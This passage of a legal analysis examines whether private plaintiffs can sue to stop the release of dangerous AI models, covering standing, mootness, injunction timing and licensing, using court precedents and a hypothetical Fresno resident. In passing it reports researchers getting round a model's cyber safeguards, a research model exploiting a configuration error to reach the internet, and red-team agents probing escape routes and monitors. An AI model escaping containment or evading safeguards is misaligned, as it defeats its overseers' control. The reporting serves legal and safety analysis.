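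That ruling is discouraging for anyone suing over an unreleased model. ChatGPT was already in public use, so the plaintiffs could have tested it as much as they liked, and the output they complained of was relatively ordinary. They still lost because they could not show that such output would involve their own articles. Someone suing before release would have to make the same showing without being able to test the model.

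### Multiplying the chances

Suppose the Fresno resident sues while the developer is still training its model, and a judge could somehow put a probability on every step between the training run and her injury. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of a step if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model as planned | 0.9 | 0.9 |
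| The model has a dangerous capability | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Its safeguards are weak at release | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| It contributes to mass harm within a year | 0.05 | 0.011 |
| The plaintiff is among the injured | 0.1 | 0.0011 |

Her chance of injury is about one in 900. An injury that unlikely is not certainly impending, and the risk is very likely not substantial either. None of the individual steps is absurd, and a 1 percent chance of mass harm from a single product would alarm most people, but a court considers the plaintiff's own risk of injury.

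If she waits until the developer releases the model, and it is clearly dangerous and badly protected, the first three steps are settled. Only the last two remain uncertain, so the probability is 0.05 times 0.1, which is 0.005, or one in 200. That is more than four times the probability before release, but her claim is still weak. A release mostly reveals facts about the model, while most of the doubt in this example is about what somebody will do with it and to whom.

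She could try to improve the last two numbers instead. If she complains only about an attack on Fresno's water, she can be nearly sure of being among the injured if it happens, so the 0.1 rises to nearly 1. But an attack on one named utility is far less likely than an attack somewhere, so the 0.05 falls. She could also look further ahead. If the yearly chance of mass harm stayed at 5 percent for five years, the total would be about 23 percent and her own risk would rise to roughly one in 44, but the injury might then be years away. In *Clapper*, Alito repeated an earlier warning that imminence is a somewhat elastic concept but that courts must not stretch it until it loses its purpose.

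Judges list the things that would have to happen and call the list speculative, without multiplying the probabilities. This can be unfair to the plaintiff, because a long chain of events can still be likely. Five steps that each have a 99 percent chance give a 95 percent chance overall. A defendant can also make one likely step look doubtful by splitting it into several. In *Clapper*, Alito showed that the plaintiffs were guessing at each step, but he did not try to estimate how good their guesses were. Breyer's evidence suggested that some of them were very good.

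The table also covers only one route to harm. Someone might steal the model before release, or the model might do damage during testing, and each extra route raises the total risk. Other developers' models raise it too. If ten developers each released a model with an independent 1.1 percent chance of causing mass harm, the chance that at least one model would do so would be about 11 percent. This makes the resident's fear more reasonable but doesn't help her much against any one company, because an order against that company would leave the other nine free to continue.

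### Small risks spread over many people

When many people are exposed, a very small risk to each person can make it nearly certain that somebody will be hurt. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a suit on this basis in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Environmental Protection Agency had permitted continued production and use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that its members would be exposed to more ultraviolet light. The court had first dismissed the case after estimating each person's yearly risk of death at about one in 4.2 billion.

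The group asked the court to reconsider, and the court changed its mind. This time the judges looked at the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer, estimated at between one in 200,000 and one in 129,000. Because the group had about 490,000 members, the court inferred that two to four of them would develop skin cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. It left open whether judges should use numbers to decide such questions at all. The group then lost on the merits.

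An association of people like the resident would probably do no better than the one whose members faced a one in 200,000 risk of skin cancer, even though her risk of one in 900 is more than 200 times as large. Skin cancers strike people more or less independently, so among 490,000 members the chance of at least one case is above 90 percent. Mass harm from an AI model would hit a great many people together or nobody. If the chance of the event is 1.1 percent, the chance that at least one member will be hurt cannot be more than 1.1 percent, however many people join. The association could expect about 550 injured members on average, but only because there is a one in 89 chance of roughly 49,000 injuries and otherwise there would be none.

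An association therefore has its best chance with a common, scattered harm. If a new model would lead to fraud against one person in 10,000, a group of the same size could expect about 49 victims, and it could reasonably say that some of its members were going to lose money. This is an odd result. The membership argument works for losses that money can usually make good and fails for the catastrophe that makes people want to stop the model in the first place. (Whether a harm's severity can make up for a low probability comes up again when a judge decides on an injunction.)

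The D.C. Circuit soon became stricter. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a consumer group argued that a federal rule on tire-pressure warning systems was too weak, partly because it gave the system 20 minutes to alert the driver. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, worried that because almost any safety rule could be tougher, anyone who drives could sue over the difference. He wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. The court asked for more evidence, found the group's statistics inadequate, and dismissed its claim in 2008.

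The resident would struggle to meet Kavanaugh's test even if releasing the developer's model made her much less safe. Suppose her yearly chance of losing her water to a cyberattack is one in 1,000 today and the release would raise it to six in 1,000. She would lose because, although a sixfold increase is surely substantial, a six-in-1,000 chance of harm probably is not.

A federal court in California would follow the Ninth Circuit, which has been more willing to accept a risk that depends on a criminal's actions. In *Krottner v. Starbucks* (2010), the court let Starbucks employees sue over the risk of identity theft after someone stole a laptop containing the unencrypted personal data of about 97,000 of them. It found the threat credible, but added that the threat would have been far less credible if the employees had sued over the risk that the laptop might be stolen. An unreleased model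 is in much the same position as the laptop before the theft. Publishing its weights would bring the case closer to *Krottner*, since anyone who wanted to misuse the model would then have it, though the stolen data, unlike model weights, also identified the potential victims.

### Present effects of a future danger

Plaintiffs can also use something that is already happening to them to bring a larger danger before a court. This worked in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Duke Power was building two nuclear stations in North and South Carolina. The federal Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Nearby residents argued that the limit was unconstitutional because a serious accident might leave them without full compensation. No accident had happened, and Duke could reasonably say that one probably never would.

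The Supreme Court heard the case anyway. Chief Justice Warren Burger relied on what the plants would do in normal operation, including releasing small amounts of radiation and heating two lakes that the residents used for recreation. After four days of hearings, the trial judge had found it substantially likely that Duke could not finish the plants without the liability limit. The harm to the lakes could therefore be traced to the limit, and striking the limit down would probably prevent that harm.

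Duke argued that the warming of lake water had no connection to compensation after a meltdown. Burger replied that the Court required such a connection only in taxpayer suits. He also found the dispute ripe, because delay would leave the residents living with the plants and the industry facing the uncertainty that Congress had passed the statute to remove. The Court then upheld the statute. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the Court should not have reached that question. He criticized the "string of contingencies" on which the case rested and suggested that the Court had issued an advisory opinion.

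The data center is the obvious AI equivalent of the power station. Its neighbors may already face noise, exhaust from gas turbines and heavy demand for water and electricity, and they can prove these harms without predicting anything about a model. But it is hard to use these harms to challenge the model itself. If a neighbor sues over exhaust, a court will make an order about exhaust, and the developer can fit better filters and continue training. The Supreme Court has since emphasized, in *DaimlerChrysler v. Cuno* (2006), that a plaintiff needs standing for each claim and each kind of relief she seeks.

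The residents in *Duke Power* avoided this problem by challenging a law on which the entire project depended. An AI plaintiff would need a similar law to challenge. If Congress limited developers' liability for catastrophes caused by their models, someone living beside a half-built data center could challenge the limit and cite the noise and exhaust as her injury. She would also have to prove that the developer would not have built the data center without the limit. Nuclear companies had told Congress that they would not build without protection. AI companies have already spent enormous sums on data centers without any such limit, so a judge might doubt that they needed one.

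Another problem is that a suit by the neighbor of a data center might settle who pays for an AI disaster without settling whether to release the model. The residents in *Duke Power* got a ruling on compensation for a nuclear accident, but no judge decided whether the reactors were safe enough to run.

### A suit to prevent the end of the world

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in federal court in Hawaii to keep the Large Hadron Collider off until somebody had shown it was safe. CERN, the European physics organization, had built the particle accelerator beneath the border between France and Switzerland. Sancho and Wagner feared that its collisions might create a small black hole or some other exotic object that would eventually destroy the Earth. They sued CERN and several American bodies that had supported the project, including the Department of Energy.

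Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September without deciding whether the fear was reasonable. The main claim depended on a statute that requires an environmental study before any major federal action. She found that the collider did not qualify, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control it. She recognized that scientists disagreed about the possible effects and that the debate mattered to more than just physicists, but the plaintiffs had not shown that she had the power to settle it.

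Wagner appealed, and in August 2010, months after the collider had begun running high-energy collisions, the Ninth Circuit ruled against him for lack of standing. The judges wrote that a plaintiff needs a credible threat of harm, and that Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments might have "potential adverse consequences." They also found that "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth," could not be attributed to the U.S. government's failure to write an environmental study, because the government was only an observer at CERN.

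The decision is short, unpublished and not binding on later courts, but it is the closest thing to a precedent for a suit about extinction. The judges gave no extra weight to the size of the feared disaster and asked the same questions they would have asked in a pollution case.

This was probably the right result. Physicists had good reason to think the collider was safe, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. But the Ninth Circuit did not discuss that evidence, and a court that rejects any fear of "potential" consequences could reject a well-supported fear as quickly as a fanciful one. Requiring a *credible* threat allows courts to distinguish the two. AI developers have no safety evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, and OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, whereas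 CERN maintained that its machine posed no danger. A plaintiff who could cite OpenAI's statement would at least have a better claim to a hearing than Wagner did.

Control is a harder obstacle for plaintiffs. Someone who sued the federal testing center over a private developer's model would have to explain how the center caused the danger, even though it takes part by agreement and does not build or release anything.

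### Hunt v. OpenAI

The same federal court in Hawaii has since heard a complaint about the dangers of AI. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who represented himself, sued OpenAI on 6 May 2025. Unlike the Fresno resident, he was complaining about products already on sale. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt explained that he turned to the courts after trying for two years to get state legislators to regulate AI, without success.

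He brought five claims under state law. He accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, designing its products defectively, designing them negligently and failing to warn people about them. He also relied on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect natural resources. He wanted the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company showed that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. In his article he described this as a pause, and said the measures should include devoting 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety research, as the company had earlier promised.

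In June, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025) reports that Hunt replied that Hawaii's courts had already established the legal framework he needed. That reply might have been a good one if the case had been in a Hawaii state court.

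Judge Jill Otake dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* on 17 September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing. She applied the "certainly impending" standard from *Clapper* and did not mention the milder standard. Hunt had alleged that AI could eliminate professional jobs, disrupt tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and spread misinformation. Otake quoted eight of these allegations, and each contained a word such as "could", "may" or "potential". She found them too speculative, and also too vague to count as a concrete injury.

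Hunt also had not explained how any of this would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii. He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy gave him a personal stake, and that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts such a stake. Otake answered that a federal court must apply the stricter federal rule, and cited an earlier decision that dismissed a plaintiff's "computer expertise" as irrelevant. She also quoted a California judge who in 2024 told the plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, another suit about AI's risks to humanity, that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

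Otake doubted that the order Hunt sought would cure his injury, even if he had shown one, because other companies with comparable systems could continue operating in Hawaii after OpenAI had left. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, although new rules would have solved only part of the problem. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had specifically authorized that kind of challenge. She noted that someone with a statutory right to a procedure does not have to meet all the normal standards for how soon the harm will come or how well a court order would prevent it, but Hunt had no such right.

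That is probably the most useful passage in the opinion for someone planning to sue before a model is released. Like Breyer's point about skipped procedures in *Ohio Forestry*, it suggests that a legislature could make such a suit easier by requiring a safety step and letting injured people enforce the requirement.

Otake decided *Hunt* on standing, not ripeness, and did not rule that Hunt had sued too early. OpenAI had released ChatGPT years before. In terms of the invented example, that release had already settled the early steps, and Hunt failed on the later ones because he could not say what was going to happen to him. A Hawaii translator who had lost her clients to ChatGPT would have had a stronger claim of injury, but she would still have had to explain how removing one company's product would bring them back. The decision is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI's products are safe.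 Otake noted that the company did not seem to dispute that using AI carries some risks, and she did not rule on its argument that the whole subject belonged to the political branches.

She gave Hunt until 8 October to try again on every claim except public trust, which she dismissed for good because that doctrine binds the state and OpenAI is a private company. She wrote that he could conceivably describe an actual or imminent injury, but that as a lawyer he would get none of the leniency courts usually show people who represent themselves. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025), which does not name the plaintiff, reports that on 9 October a federal judge in Honolulu ordered OpenAI to respond to an amended complaint and a request to halt the use of AI in the state. *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's,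 2025) reports that a week later OpenAI repeated that potential future harms were not an injury, and that an order removing it from Hawaii would not prevent them.

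## Why a suit after release can come too late

Given these decisions, the Fresno resident could wait to sue until the developer has released the model and somebody has misused it. She could then describe her injury without guessing. The relief a judge could still grant her would depend on how the developer had released the model and what had happened since.

### What a withdrawal can undo

A developer that runs its model as a hosted service can switch it off within hours. Anthropic did this in June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government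 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government directed the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The directive came from the Commerce Department, not a court. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing an export control rule that required the company to get permission before giving any foreign national access. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

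Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable's users got it back on 1 July, after about 19 days without it.

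A judge who found a hosted model unlawful could order the same kind of withdrawal, or let the developer restore the model after fixing a particular fault. That supports the developer's argument that the resident can safely wait. But the Commerce Department acted without a hearing, while the resident would have to file a suit and produce evidence. She probably would not have known about the Amazon report, which the government had but the public did not. Ghaffary and Eastland also write that the department's action raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model at all.

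Switching off a hosted model prevents further use, but it does not undo what people have already done with it. Someone who used Fable on 10 June to find a flaw in a water utility's software would still have known about the flaw on 13 June. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which might help the police find an attacker but would not restore Fresno's water. On 12 June Anthropic said that it knew of no bypass of the safeguards that had led to a harmful result.

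If a developer has released a model's weights openly, an order to take down the files would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Those people could also remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Anthropic's new filter worked because every request to Fable passed through the company's systems, but requests to a downloaded copy do not pass through the developer's systems.

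### How fast courts move

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. Federal courts can act faster, but only provisionally. A temporary restraining order granted without hearing from the other side can last 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for another 14 unless the other side agrees to more. A preliminary injunction lasts longer but takes longer to get, because both sides usually submit evidence and argue. Elon Musk waited about three months for a ruling on his request to block OpenAI's conversion, and xAI waited about nine weeks for one on its request to suspend California's training-data law.

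The table compares some of these periods with Epoch AI's figure. The time to trial is a rough national figure for federal civil suits, and busy courts take longer.

| Step | Time | Changes of leading model at one every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining order with one extension | 4 weeks | 0.6 |
| xAI's suit in California, from filing to the ruling on an injunction | 9 weeks | 1.3 |
| The same suit, from that ruling to the appeal hearing | 37 weeks | 5.3 |
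| A typical civil suit, from filing to trial | about 3 years | about 22 |

Appeals are slow even when courts expedite them. The Ninth Circuit's special schedule for preliminary injunction appeals gives the appealing side 28 days to file its opening brief, the other side 28 days to answer, and the appealing side 21 days to reply. Briefing can therefore take 11 weeks before the judges hear argument and decide the appeal.

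Epoch AI's figure slightly overstates the problem for courts, because it counts changes of lead among all developers. A company does not necessarily replace its own best model every seven weeks, and it may keep an old model running after a new one arrives. For example, Anthropic sends requests blocked by Fable's filter to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 therefore remained in use after Fable's launch, and a suit could still have sought to stop it.

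The resident's greater problem is still the lack of advance notice. A judge can rule on the day she files, but even a same-day ruling comes too late if the developer announces the model and publishes its weights on the same morning.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the federal government did have notice. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out what he believed was the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department told them the draft contained secret information, and when they refused to remove that information, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Act expressly allows the government to seek an injunction against anyone about to reveal restricted nuclear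 data.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He acknowledged that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes a great deal of equipment, money and skill, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, in which case, he wrote, "the right to publish becomes moot."

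The magazine appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard argument on 13 September. Three days later a Madison newspaper published a long letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, so the appeals court never decided whether Warren had been right. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

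Warren compared the harm of wrongly granting an injunction with the harm of wrongly refusing one. That reasoning would help somebody trying to stop an open-weight release, where a wrongful refusal may be the only error nobody can correct. But his injunction bound only the magazine and the people working with it, so it became useless once a stranger published the same ideas.

Model weights should be harder to duplicate than Morland's article, because nobody can reconstruct them from public documents the way a determined amateur could find the bomb's principles in libraries. A court that stopped a developer from publishing its weights could therefore keep them private, unless somebody stole them. But it could not stop a rival from training and publishing a model with similar abilities. If a comparable open model was likely to appear within a few months, the injunction would give the resident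 about that much time, which could still help if her water utility used it to repair its systems.

### The gun files

The states that sued in *Washington v. Department of State* (2018) had one day to stop the release of files for 3D-printed guns. Cody Wilson, founder of the Texas company Defense Distributed, had first posted files for a plastic pistol in 2013. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told him he might be breaking arms export rules and he took them down. His company sued the department in 2015. The government won the early rulings but unexpectedly settled in June 2018 and agreed to let the company publish.

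Defense Distributed announced that it would release the files on 1 August. Washington and several other states sued on 30 July, and Judge Robert Lasnik granted a restraining order the next day, largely on procedural grounds. He thought the states would probably win on their argument that the State Department could not drop its controls without first notifying Congress. On 27 August he replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction.

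The order came quickly but did not contain the files. The company had begun uploading them a few days early, other people already had copies from 2013, and a group of gun-rights organizations put some of the files on a new website within hours of the ruling. The government's lawyers and the company argued that there was little left to protect. Lasnik disagreed, saying that an obscure copy elsewhere online did not make it harmless to post the files on a well-known site. His reasoning matters for open weights because a developer that had already lost control of some copies would make the company's argument. But Lasnik also noted that the export rules did not stop Wilson from mailing the files within the United States, and Wilson began selling them that way the next day.

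In November 2019 Lasnik ruled for the states and threw out the department's decision. The government then tried again, using formal rules to move many guns and their related files from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. Another judge blocked the change for the files in March 2020, but a divided Ninth Circuit reversed him in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Commerce's rules still required a license to post many ready-to-print files online, so the states kept some of the protection they wanted.

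By suing one day early, the states kept the federal controls in place for almost three years, until a ruling that the court lacked the power to decide the case. If Lasnik had waited until he was sure he had that power, the files would have been lawfully online throughout. But he also stopped a company from publishing for a long time in a case the states ultimately could not sustain. A judge asked to block the release of a developer's weights would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows this.

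The plaintiffs in both cases also had advantages that the resident lacks. They were governments, they knew in advance what the defendant would publish, and each could cite a statute that controlled the information. The resident would be a private person with a few hours' notice and perhaps no statute to cite.

### When the case is over

If she files in time but the judge does not rule before the launch, the developer will probably argue that her case is moot. To win, it would have to show that the court can no longer give her any effective remedy, which is difficult. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the church was fighting an order that gave tax investigators tapes of its conversations with its lawyers. The investigators got the tapes while the church's appeal was pending, and the lower court dismissed the appeal as moot. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because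 a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its copies, even though this would not undo the loss of privacy.

The resident could use this decision after either kind of release. With a hosted model, she could ask the judge to order its withdrawal. With open weights, she could ask for an order to stop the developer from distributing more copies or publishing updates. A claim for money over an injury she has already suffered would also survive the launch. Release therefore does not automatically make a suit moot, but it may leave her with a live case and a nearly worthless remedy, a problem that mootness law does not solve.

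A suit is more likely to become moot when the developer stops doing what the plaintiff complained about, but an exception called voluntary cessation protects plaintiffs. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), environmental groups sued the owner of a South Carolina waste incinerator for repeatedly putting more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Soon after they sued, the company was substantially complying with the permit. The appeals court found the case moot, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a defendant who stops after a suit begins must make it "absolutely clear" that the wrongful conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again. Otherwise a company could stop whenever somebody sued and resume once the judge dismissed the case.

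Ginsburg also explained why the filing date matters. A plaintiff must show at filing that harm is likely enough to give her standing. If the defendant later stops the conduct, the defendant must show that it will not resume. A chance of future misconduct that is too speculative to start a case can therefore be enough to continue one.

The Court applied this rule strictly in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that the government had put him on its No Fly List for unlawful reasons and that FBI agents had offered to take him off if he became an informant. After he sued, the government removed him from the list, and an official declared that it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. In a unanimous opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, the Court held that the case was not moot because the declaration did not rule out listing Fikre again if he did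 the same things in the future, such as attending a particular mosque.

A sufficiently firm promise can end a case. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike sued a smaller shoe company over a design, and the smaller company challenged Nike's trademark. Nike then promised, permanently and unconditionally, not to sue over any of its rival's existing shoes or close imitations of them. The Court found the challenge moot because it could not imagine a shoe that would infringe the trademark and fall outside the promise. An AI developer could make a comparable commitment by irrevocably promising never to release a particular model, or by deleting its weights. A blog post describing the company's current plans would be far too weak.

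### A model replaced before judgment

Suppose the resident sues over a hosted model, and a year later the developer replaces it with a new one. The developer could probably prove that it will never bring back the old model, which costs more to run and is less capable. If her suit concerns only that model, it is likely to be moot.

The resident would reply that the new model threatens her in the same way. *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993) supports her. Building contractors challenged a city ordinance that reserved some contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities. Before the Supreme Court ruled, the city repealed the ordinance and adopted a different version. The Court refused to dismiss the case because the new ordinance disadvantaged the contractors in the same fundamental way. But the judges in that case could read both ordinances, whereas a judge cannot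 learn what a new model does, or how good its safeguards are, by reading about the old one. Even if the resident's case survived, she might need new tests and new experts, and by the time she had them, the developer might have replaced the model again.

Another exception covers disputes that are capable of repetition yet evading review. The Supreme Court restated it in *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016). Kingdomware, a small business owned by a disabled veteran, complained that the Department of Veterans Affairs had ignored a law favoring such businesses when it awarded a contract to another company. That company finished the work before the case reached the Court. The Court heard the case anyway because the contract had lasted less than two years, too short for full review, and because the department would probably treat Kingdomware the same way again.

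The resident could easily show that the dispute is short-lived if frontier models keep changing at close to the present rate. Repetition is harder to show, because she must expect to face the same wrong again. The developer would argue that each model has its own capabilities and safeguards. The resident could respond by quoting Chief Justice Roberts in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), a case about election advertisements: "History repeats itself, but not at the level of specificity demanded by the FEC." The group in that case only had to show that it would run materially similar advertisements in future, not identical ones.

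Whether the suit survives the model's replacement may therefore depend on how the plaintiff describes the wrong. A complaint that one model is dangerous depends on that model's features, so it ends when the developer replaces the model. A complaint that the developer launches every model without a legally required test is much more likely to survive, and an order to perform the test would also apply to the next model.

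She would also have to ask for emergency relief promptly. In *Headwaters v. Bureau of Land Management* (1989), an environmental group challenged timber sales on federal land in Oregon but did not ask for a stay of the logging during its appeal, and loggers cut the trees. The Ninth Circuit found the case moot and refused to apply the exception, because a prompt request for a stay could have preserved the dispute. A plaintiff who let a launch go ahead and then complained that models change too quickly for courts could not use the exception either.

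### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026, and each pause would have given it an argument that a court had nothing to stop. It announced the first pause on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

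The September pause was broader. OpenAI suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Florida filed its motion during this pause, and OpenAI replied that it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*.

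The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. A judge who relied only on the company's public statements could have believed for three weeks that there was no training to stop. The pause lasted 11 days, less than the 14 days a restraining order normally lasts.

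If someone with standing had sued before September, the pause should not have made the case moot, because OpenAI never promised to stop for good and later resumed. OpenAI's stronger argument for mootness would have been that it had fixed the problem. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and routes to the internet, and OpenAI repaired these and tightened its network restrictions before restarting. It also said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

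Under *Laidlaw*, that probably would not be enough. In August, OpenAI described new controls on internet access, but a model still got past its restrictions in September. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, the company also expects to need more pauses as new problems arise. That admission makes it hard to argue that the problem could not reasonably be expected to recur.

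The exception for short-lived disputes could help if the suit concerned one training run, which may finish long before trial. The plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI was likely to conduct another run with the same alleged defect and that it would threaten her again. The incidents of July and September are decent evidence of a recurring containment problem, but much weaker evidence that the next escape would injure the same person.

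Somebody who files during a pause is in a weaker position, because she must show that harm is imminent when the developer has stopped work. In OpenAI's case she could at least say that the company meant to restart soon. Anthropic's latest delay would be harder to challenge. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A resident who sued in December would be challenging a model that did not exist and whose schedule the developer had said might change. The exceptions to mootness would not help her because, as Ginsburg wrote in *Laidlaw*, they do not apply to a plaintiff who lacked standing when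 she filed.

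## Government approval as a basis for suing before release

If federal law required a licence to release a frontier model, the Fresno resident would have a government decision to challenge before the launch. The developer would apply, and an agency would test the model and decide whether to approve its release. The approval would have a date, so she would know when to sue. The agency would have to compile its evidence and give reasons. It would already have forecast what the model will do, so a judge reviewing the approval would only have to decide whether the agency had followed the law and had reasonable grounds.

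A government can require approval at several stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers similar controls on training a model, publishing its weights and offering access through a programming interface. A training permit would matter most for a model the developer means to keep for itself, because a resident could challenge the permit even though there would be no launch.

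### Which government decisions a court can review

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute on how agencies make decisions. Unless another law provides for review, the plaintiff must challenge a "final agency action." The Supreme Court set out the usual test for finality in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that an irrigation project in Oregon and California threatened two endangered species of fish, and recommended minimum water levels in two reservoirs. Ranchers who expected to get less water sued. The government argued that the Service had only advised the Bureau of Reclamation, which ran the project and would make the final decision.

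The Court unanimously let the ranchers sue. Justice Scalia wrote that the agency must have finished deciding, not just issued a tentative or intermediate ruling, and that its decision must settle somebody's rights or obligations or be one from which "legal consequences will flow." The Service's advice met this test because it changed the Bureau's legal position. The Bureau could harm some of the fish without breaking the Endangered Species Act if it followed the recommended conditions, but it risked penalties if it ignored them.

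A release licence would pass this test easily, because releasing the model without one would be illegal. A government test report is a harder case. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a peat-mining business challenged the Corps' finding that its land contained federally protected waters. The finding did not require the business to do anything, but Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the opposite finding would have protected the owner from government enforcement for five years, so the unfavorable one withheld a legal benefit. By the same reasoning, a court might review a federal assessment of an AI model if a good result shielded the developer from enforcement.

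Even if the approval is final, the plaintiff still needs standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that made an abortion drug easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they did not prescribe the drug and could not show that other people's use of it would injure them. The resident might lose in the same way. A licence requirement would help her a little with causation, since the developer could not lawfully release the model without the agency's permission, but she would still have to show that an attack on Fresno's water was likely enough.

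### When an agency does nothing

Courts are much less willing to hear the resident's case if the complaint is that officials knew about a dangerous model and did nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of the drugs because it had never approved them for executions. The agency declined, and the prisoners sued.

Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. He reasoned that an agency has to consider its budget, priorities and chances of winning, much as a prosecutor does, and that it does not use its power against anyone when it declines to enforce. Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when the agency must act. Rehnquist left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its responsibilities.

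In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists claimed that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles ruin land in Utah that a statute required it to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. Scalia, again for a unanimous Court, wrote that a judge can compel an agency to act only when it has failed to take a specific action that the law requires. The statute required the Bureau to protect the land but let it choose how. He reasoned that if judges enforced such broad duties, they would end up running the agency.

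No one can currently sue to force an agency to evaluate a frontier model before release, because no federal statute requires an evaluation. A plaintiff might have a claim if Congress gave an agency 90 days to decide every licence application and the agency missed the deadline. Even then, under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, the judge could order the agency to decide but could not order it to refuse the licence.

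### Engineered bacteria and engineered alfalfa

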